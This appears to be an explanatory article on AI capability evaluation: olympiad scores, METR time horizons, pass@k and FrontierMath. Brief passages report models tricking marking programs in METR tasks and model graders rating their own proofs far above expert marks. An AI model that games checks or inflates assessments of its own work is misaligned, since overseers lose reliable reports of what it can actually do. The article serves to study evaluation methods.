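| 35 | 28 | 35 |
| 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 | 42 | 35 |

Real systems do not have such a sharp limit, but the Rasch model leads to much the same conclusion. If we assume that five MOHS points correspond to one unit of difficulty, the 2024 paper gives about 3.6 times as much information about a system halfway between 25 and 50 as the 2025 paper does.

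A gold medal gives no information beyond the score, because the mark needed for one depends on how the human contestants do. In three of the ten years before 2025, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the other seven it took five. People and models also find different problems hard. No publicly available model solved the 2025 problem that was easiest for people, rated 5, which involved covering a triangle of points with lines. The experimental models solved it, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in one sentence.

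A problem's position on the paper is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Before the 2025 competition, Epoch AI estimated a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or solve any problem in a notably creative way. Two models then solved problem 3. That problem is normally one of the hardest on the paper, but Chen rated the 2025 one at 25. Chen gave only two of the third problems from 2000 to 2024 a rating that low, and none a lower one.

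Epoch AI based its case heavily on one coach's ratings, so it also examined the problems and the models' solutions. It found that the obvious approach worked on most of the five solved problems, and that all five required only abilities that earlier models had already shown. No model found even the right answer to the sixth.

The medals did provide evidence of reliability, because each experimental model could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five solutions were complete proofs. Models had been much less reliable a few months before.

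### Right answers and valid proofs

A correct answer without a proof earns full marks on an AIME problem but at most 1 point out of 7 on an IMO problem, so the same work can count as a success on one kind of test and a failure on the other.

Problem 3 of the 2026 IMO shows how large the difference can be. Two players share a stick of length 1. The first marks up to n points on it, the second marks up to n more, and they cut the stick at every mark. They then take turns choosing pieces, starting with the first player. Contestants had to find the largest total length that the first player can guarantee. For n = 1, 2 and 3, the answers are 2/3, 4/7 and 8/15, and anyone who worked these out could guess the general formula:

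largest guaranteed length = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

The proof is much harder. It must show, among other things, that the second player can always hold the first to this length. In *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, Evan Chen (2026) describes a common and plausible approach, in which the second player keeps cutting one of the two longest pieces, and gives a stick in five pieces on which it fails. The US team, which finished second, scored 27 out of 42 on this problem, its lowest total on any of the six, according to IMO results. Problems 1, 2 and 6 had no final answer to mark, so a test that marks only answers could not have included them.

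AI models' results on the two kinds of test were very different in the spring of 2025. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new competitions soon after they took place. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 92% of that year's AIME problems correctly, better than the top 1% of human participants, but no model in the study reached 25% on the USAMO.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the USAMO test in detail. Eleven models attempted each problem four times, and two experts independently marked every solution. The best result, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the competition, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest, accounted for all but a fraction of a point. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the need for proofs explains only part of the gap between models' scores on the two competitions.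 But the markers found errors that a test of final answers would often miss, such as checking a pattern in a few small cases and asserting that it always holds.

Marking proofs takes a lot of work, so Petrov and colleagues tried using models as markers, giving each one a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human experts. The newer o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. Checking proofs in Lean avoids biased marking, but models must then write their proofs in Lean, which the FATE results showed is an added difficulty.

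### Perfect scores in 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42 on the problems from the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July (GMA, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*). The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had a limited time to respond. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers had marked its model's solutions and that no human had helped the model. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

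Deedy Das, an investor, then gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. He reported that all four scored 42. Das ran this test himself, without the official markers.

At least six systems have scored full marks on the IMO, so it cannot show which of them is strongest or how far any of them exceeds the level of the test. This loss of information is called a ceiling effect, and it occurs when a test has too few problems hard enough for the models taking it.

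The rise from 35 points to 42 also doesn't measure how much AI improved in a year, because the two exams had different problems. On the 2024 exam, a system could have scored 42 by solving problems with difficulty ratings no higher than 45.

### What competitions can still measure

A test that is too easy for the strongest models can still rank weaker and cheaper ones. Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's perfect score came from dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family. The software company Cline tested inexpensive models on the same problems, and its *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* reports that a DeepSeek model scored at least the 29 points needed for gold. Competitions can therefore show how quickly a once-rare ability becomes cheap and widely available, even when they no longer show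 what the best model can do.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Each problem is worth a sixth of the total, and Cline warns that even a reworded prompt or an extra attempt can affect the result.

Competitions are also a good test of reliability because the rules can limit a model to one submission per problem. A model that solves every problem at least once in ten attempts may still be unlikely to solve a whole paper under that limit. If it has a 90% chance on each of six problems and the outcomes are independent, it will get a perfect score only 53% of the time. A model with a 99% chance on each problem would get a perfect score 94% of the time. A single perfect score isn't enough to tell these two models apart, but repeated runs on several papers could be.

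Competitions also set new problems each year, which a model cannot have memorised if it finished training before the competition. Balunović and colleagues found strong signs that many models had seen the 2024 AIME in training. A model that does well on old problems and clearly worse on equally hard new ones has probably benefited from seeing the old ones in training.

The official marking may turn out to be the most useful part. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that in 2025 the IMO's own judges marked AI solutions by the standards they had refined over decades for human ones. It suggests doing the same in other fields where people already judge each other's work, for example by entering AI papers for awards at research conferences.

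### Harder tests than competitions

MathArena, which Balunović and colleagues began with competition problems, has retired all of its competition benchmarks, including the 2026 USAMO. Dekoninck and colleagues explain that models had come close to the maximum score and that the problems could leak into training data. The project now takes its questions from recent research papers and replaces them regularly. ArXivMath has questions with a final answer, and ArXivLean requires a proof in Lean. In BrokenArXiv, the model is told to prove a false statement and scores highest if it points out that the statement is false.

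| Model | ArXivMath, October 2026 | BrokenArXiv, October 2026 | ArXivLean, September 2026 | Expected performance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% | 62.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% | 54.3% |

The last column is an average over all the current questions, with item response theory used to estimate results for questions a model has not attempted. By this measure, o4-mini would score 17.6%. It averaged 87% on four final-answer competitions in 2025, when it was among the best models in the world. GPT-6.1 Sol would presumably score close to 100% on those competitions, so they would show only a small part of the improvement between the two models.

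The ranking of models still depends on the type of marking. Gemini 4 Argon did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on final answers in October but far worse on the false statements in BrokenArXiv. Gemini scored 39.8% on that test, while a model that always admitted it could not find a proof would score 67%. Claude Opus 5.5 led on Lean proofs, which Dekoninck and colleagues think may be due to its skill at programming.

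A language model drafts the ArXivMath questions, which might favour some models over others. Dekoninck and colleagues checked ArXivMath against the hardest part of FrontierMath, whose problems come from human experts. Across 28 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95.

Moving to research mathematics removed the ceiling only briefly. In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues made ArXivMath harder by concentrating on questions that had been open until a recent paper answered them. These made up 25 of that month's 57 questions, but GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 55 of the 57 correctly. ArXivLean leaves more room for higher scores, partly because its makers can choose harder statements. A human reviewer currently keeps only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean, because the models scored close to zero without this step.

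Epoch AI argues that reasoning benchmarks no longer work when built the usual way, from plain-text problems that are easy to mark and that human experts can solve within several hours. It expects that test makers can still find hard problems by giving up any one of these features. They could add pictures, accept answers that are harder to mark, use problems that no human has solved, or set much longer tasks, whose difficulty depends partly on how long they would take a person.

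## Task length as a measure of difficulty: time horizons

The best-known measure of difficulty for longer tasks is how long they take a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates a software task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and then estimates the length of task each model can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

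This measure is easy to understand because it uses a familiar unit. Most people understand the difference between a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one more easily than a gap of 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which few people can interpret. However, METR has to assume that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI models.

### From human times to a horizon

From January 2026 until an update in November, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

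METR first pays people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI models get. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded.

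Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, using a formula that METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its own method. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

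where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. This is close to the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The main difference is that the slope belongs to the AI model and not to the problem, so two models can change places when the required success rate changes.

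Suppose a model attempts five unrelated tasks eight times each, and each task takes people four times as long as the one before.

| Human time | Successes in 8 runs | Observed rate | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 8 | 100% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 0% | 4% |

The fitting software gives one hour for h and 1.15 for β. The 50% horizon is h itself, and the 80% horizon is

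h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which comes to about 18 minutes. The model's average accuracy on the five tasks is 50%. If the tester dropped the 16-hour task, average accuracy would rise to 63%, but the 50% horizon would only move from 60 minutes to 66.

Some of METR's tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR groups its tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight when fitting the curve. For example, sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate the error from chance, METR resamples the data many times, randomly picking families, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

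### How to read a two-hour horizon

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares these figures with those of earlier models. The hardest problem a model has solved usually lies well above its 50% horizon, though people often take the horizon to be the longest task the model has ever completed. A curve through GPT-5's two points gives it a 26% chance on an eight-hour task, so a suite with several tasks of that length would probably include some that it solved.

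A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work without help. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model's successes and failures balance across different tasks, which doesn't mean that the model has even odds on each task of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six runs of the same task would all agree only about 3% of the time.

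METR's data on other models show the same pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty for a model, which affects what the horizon implies about reliability. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the model, it would be nearly eight times shorter on a curve with GPT-5's slope. Models are therefore more consistent than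 the curve alone suggests, but this includes repeatedly failing at the same tasks.

The variation between tasks also makes "80% horizon" ambiguous. It can mean the length at which 80% of all attempts succeed, which is what METR reports, or the length at which the model has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for that length. Another statistician, Moss, found that the two horizons differ by about a factor of ten, according to Zhao.

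Developers of systems that must almost never fail would want a 99% horizon, and critics have asked why METR does not publish one. METR replies that it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, for which good human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, because if faulty instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

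### Running out of long tasks

Even in 2025, the benchmark had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended on only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at other work. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it harder to train on the tasks themselves but does not prevent training on similar ones.

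In January 2026, METR moved to the larger suite and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But models soon reached the limit of what this suite could measure too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

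The interval was so wide because few tasks were still hard for the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that only 19 tasks were estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but thought the results on these 19 tasks were strong evidence of a real advance.

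When a model's 50% horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in a suite, an extra failure can also raise the fitted estimate. Suppose a stronger model attempts the five tasks in the worked example. It solves the three shortest every time, the four-hour task six times out of eight and the 16-hour task four times out of eight. The fit gives a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 4.8 hours. If the model had also failed once at the shortest task, its 50% horizon would rise to 25 hours, while its 80% horizon would fall to 2.6 hours.

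This happens because the first curve gives the model only about a one in a thousand chance of failing a task that short. A single failure makes that curve very improbable, so the software fits a flatter one. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length because there are no tasks longer than 16 hours to lower it.

METR found the same effect in its real data. When it changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every run of every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The model's horizons also varied among reasonable choices of curve, by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and two at 80%. A curve with one slope shared by all AI models, as in the Rasch model, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

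The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. Without the 34 publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate because the model is generally good at such tasks.

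METR had also found that an incorrect term in its fitting software made all the curves too shallow. Correcting it in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This change is within the confidence intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. From then on, the chart could show that a new model was beyond the range of the test, but not how far beyond it.

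### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the abilities that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

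Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Cotra reports that from 2019 to 2025 this length doubled a little less than twice a year, which is less than a fourfold annual increase.

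Even people who follow these measurements closely had expected slower progress. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised this to over 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build enough hard tasks to measure a horizon that long.

The longer tasks make the measurement less precise. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive. A figure of "about a working week" therefore depends on judgments of how long the work would take, as well as on how often the models succeed.

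Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few tasks of this kind, so they give little basis for a trend.

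One likely reason for the difference is how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, works best when a program can check each attempt. This is possible for code and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a research idea was any good. METR's older tasks were marked pass or fail by a program, so they came from the area where this kind of training has worked best.

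### Test tasks and ordinary work

The same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart gives a very misleading picture of ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, the real-world horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Naam also found that the gap had grown since June.

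For this comparison, Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using horizons measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Some may also come from using an 80% success rate. In METR's own data for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only about a tenth of the 50% horizon and depended heavily on the choice of curve. But gaps of 33 and 41 times are too large to attribute to these choices alone without further evidence.

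METR has warned against reading its time horizons as a measure of ordinary work. The human experts it times are new to each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they need longer than a colleague who knows the project. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. In METR's original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

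METR also found that horizons in other fields grow at a similar exponential rate but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In these replies, METR answers the charge that it misread its own data but also concedes much of Naam's case. If a model has a one-week horizon on METR's tasks, a company still can't assume that it will succeed half the time on a week's work from one of its employees.

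### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were exact, although people's times vary a great deal. METR estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow that to a factor of about 1.6. For tasks with only an expert's estimate, about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

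These errors tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because more of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there through overestimation than through underestimation. METR tried to measure the effect by adding more random error to the times, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anything from zero to 60% for the leading models.

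A simpler check treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. A few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths therefore cannot explain the long horizons.

Failed human attempts create an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, but people who give up or fail would often have needed longer. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

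The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be too, but the growth rate would stay the same. METR's data therefore support claims about how fast horizons are growing much better than claims about how long a particular model's horizon is.

The measured growth rate of horizons could also be too low if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for the easier tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

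### When longer does not mean harder

Even if human times were measured perfectly, longer tasks might not be harder for AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating the shape of the relationship from the data.

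They used two statistical models. The first replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. The second was a form of item response theory that used human time to predict each task's difficulty for AI. It allowed tasks to be harder or easier than their length suggests, and tasks in the same family tended to differ from the prediction in the same direction.

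Human time predicted difficulty well overall, and the relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range. But difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was little harder for the AI models than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 could therefore take a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

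Measured horizons have grown exponentially, but a constant doubling time does not mean that ability has grown at a constant rate, since some doublings were easier than others. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and later models had to cross most of the flat stretch, where longer tasks are not much harder. The leading models are now far beyond it, at lengths where the 228 tasks give little or no information. There could be another flat stretch among tasks that take several days, in which case horizons would rise quickly for a while without a matching rise in ability.

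It is also unclear why models fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5, but GPT-5's measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Ord later concluded that the chance of failing in each minute probably falls as a task goes on.

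Zhao showed that METR's curve cannot settle this, because a slow fall at longer lengths has two possible explanations. Models may become less likely to fail once they are well into a task, or some tasks of every length may be easy for them and others nearly impossible. To test these explanations, Zhao gave two openly available models the same sequence of steps, once as a whole task and once as the first half of a longer one. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task was twice as long. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, not only because there are more steps where a model can fail.

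For the longest projects, Cotra doubts that human time measures difficulty at all. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But a team can usually split up a project that would take one person several months, and AI agents may be able to do the same. METR already excludes the simplest cases by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most large software projects, however, lie between a set of separate tasks and a single indivisible problem.

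If long projects could be fully divided into smaller tasks, a model that could reliably do two weeks' work might be able to make progress on a project of any size, and a one-year horizon would indicate little more ability than a one-month horizon. Cotra expects this will not quite work, because dividing a large project well is itself difficult and may take months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring such projects by the calendar time a large team would need, which counts only the work that extra people cannot speed up.

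## Problems solved at least once in many attempts

If a model completes a much longer task once in twenty tries, that success barely raises its time horizon at a 50% or 80% success rate. It does count towards pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

Pass@k describes what a user can get from the model only if the user can recognise a correct solution. A programmer can run 32 versions of a program against tests and keep one that passes, and someone misusing a model may be able to check its attempts in a similar way. A student who can't tell which of 32 answers is correct gains little from having them all.

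### From success probability to pass@k

If a model's success probability on a problem is p and its attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the chance that this does not happen, averaged over the problems:

pass@k = average of [1 − (1 − p)^k] over all problems

With k = 1, this is the expected average accuracy.

Testers don't know p, only that the model succeeded c times in n attempts. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose p is 50% and the tester makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The formula gives 0% if neither attempt succeeds, 75% if one does and 100% if both do. These outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the average estimate is 62.5%.

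Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use the standard estimator, which avoids this bias:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. In the two-attempt example, the estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75% when weighted by their probabilities.

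If a model has any chance of solving a problem, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99.996% chance in 1,000. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any answer, so with unlimited attempts pass@k would be a poor measure of skill.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, Cover@τ, that makes the required reliability explicit. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. Cover@0.8, for example, counts only the problems that the model solves in at least 80% of attempts.

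They illustrate it with two models, called C and D here. C has a 50% chance of solving each problem. D always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. C has a Cover@0.2 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of 0%, while D scores 50% on both.

Pass@k can be calculated from Cover@τ. For a single problem with success probability p,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, with τ going from 0 to p

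A problem counts towards Cover@τ at every value of τ up to its own p. Averaging over all the problems therefore gives

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ going from 0 to 1

So pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). With one attempt, the weight is the same at every τ. As k grows, the weight shifts towards the lowest success rates.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k of model C | Pass@k of model D | Share of the weight on success rates below 10% |
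|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 50% | 57% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 50% | 97% |

C beats D on pass@k for every k above 1, even though D is better for anyone who needs a success rate above 50%. Dragoi and colleagues prove that a model at least as good at every value of τ is also at least as good on pass@k for every k. This example shows that the reverse is false.

None of these measures takes the difficulty of the problems into account. If D solves the easier half of the test, its difficulty threshold and the hardest problem it has solved are both in the middle of the difficulty range. C has a 50% success rate at every difficulty, so it has no definite 50% threshold, and it will probably solve the hardest problem on the test within a few runs. To learn how hard a problem a model can solve, testers have to look at which problems count toward its pass@k.

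Real models can show as large a gap between occasional and consistent success. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models eight attempts at each of 160 bookkeeping tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 completed the most tasks at least once, at 21.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks on all eight attempts, at 2.6%. A third model, Claude Fable 5, led on the benchmark's main score, which gives credit for partly correct work.

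### FrontierMath

FrontierMath provides the most informative public record of rare successes. Epoch AI built this benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians because the leading models were getting similar scores on older mathematics tests, and released it in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

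The original 300 problems fall into three tiers, which henry (2026) describes in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Tier 1 is close to difficult undergraduate work or olympiad problems, though solutions may need more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at the level of advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles a beginning doctoral student's exploratory research. Leading models at first solved less than 2% of the problems.

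In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each author typically spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own field, then turned the result into a question that a program can grade.

On FrontierMath, a model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program. Most answers are large integers or complicated exact expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one, even in hundreds of attempts. This makes the benchmark well suited to pass@k.

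OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. The results show little sign of this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when GPT-5.2 Pro attempted Tier 4 in January 2026, it solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those Epoch AI had withheld.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Some earlier studies found that pass@k rises by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubles. If that continued, any benchmark would eventually approach 100%. In October 2025 Epoch AI tested whether FrontierMath behaves this way by doing 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

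| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of the 290 | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before it. If that pattern held, going from 32 runs to 64 would add about half a point, and further runs would add nothing. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably never pass 50%, though it couldn't rule out a very slow rise that never stops.

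The table also gives a rough idea of how reliable the successes were. A run that solves 85 problems covers 63% of the 134 that GPT-5 solved at least once, so the model must have solved many of those problems fairly consistently.

Epoch AI reached its total of 165 solved problems by pooling these results with 95 runs of other models and settings. When it divided the runs into six groups, 140 of these problems were solved in at least two. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run did.

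ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. It was the only system in the pool that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result. The share of problems it solved at least once (pass@k) also rose more steeply, from 27% with one run to 49% with 16. The tools a tester allows in each attempt can therefore matter as much as the number of attempts.

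Epoch AI estimated how far the pooled figure could rise by adding possible further gains to the 57% already solved: one percentage point for GPT-5, six for ChatGPT Agent and, as a guess, six for all the other models combined. This gives a limit of 70%. The true limit was probably lower, because the sum assumes that no two groups of runs would newly solve the same problem.

### What zero successes can rule out

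Epoch AI also picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. Counting the original runs, all 132 attempts at each problem failed.

The success probability on such a problem could still be above zero. The highest value that is reasonably compatible with 132 failures is the one at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

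(1 − p)^132 = 0.05, so p = 2.2%

The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives almost the same result. Epoch AI chose these problems because the first 32 attempts had failed, so the 100 new attempts are less biased evidence. On their own, they rule out success probabilities above about 3%.

Pooling the ten problems gives a tighter limit, but only on their average. GPT-5 made a thousand new attempts without a success, which implies that its mean success probability on these problems was below 0.3%.

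A model may fail many times at a problem it is able to solve. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, so its chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand. The model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once, and with 132 attempts its chance would be only 12%. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within the model's reach.

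Ten problems are also a small sample of 125. If 31 of the 125 could have been solved within 100 more attempts, a random draw of ten would still have missed all 31 about 5% of the time. The experiment makes it unlikely that most of the unsolved problems could have been solved this way, but a quarter of them could have been. Epoch AI also later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some of the unsolved ones may have been impossible to get right.

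### Did rare successes predict later ones?

Epoch AI expected that if a model had found the right ideas for a problem once, later models would be more likely to solve it reliably. Tier 4 can be used to test this, because Epoch AI has published how many Tier 4 problems at least one model had solved.

By January 2026, models had solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 11 of those 13 (85%) and four of the other 35 (11%). An earlier success on any run therefore strongly predicted success by the next leading model.

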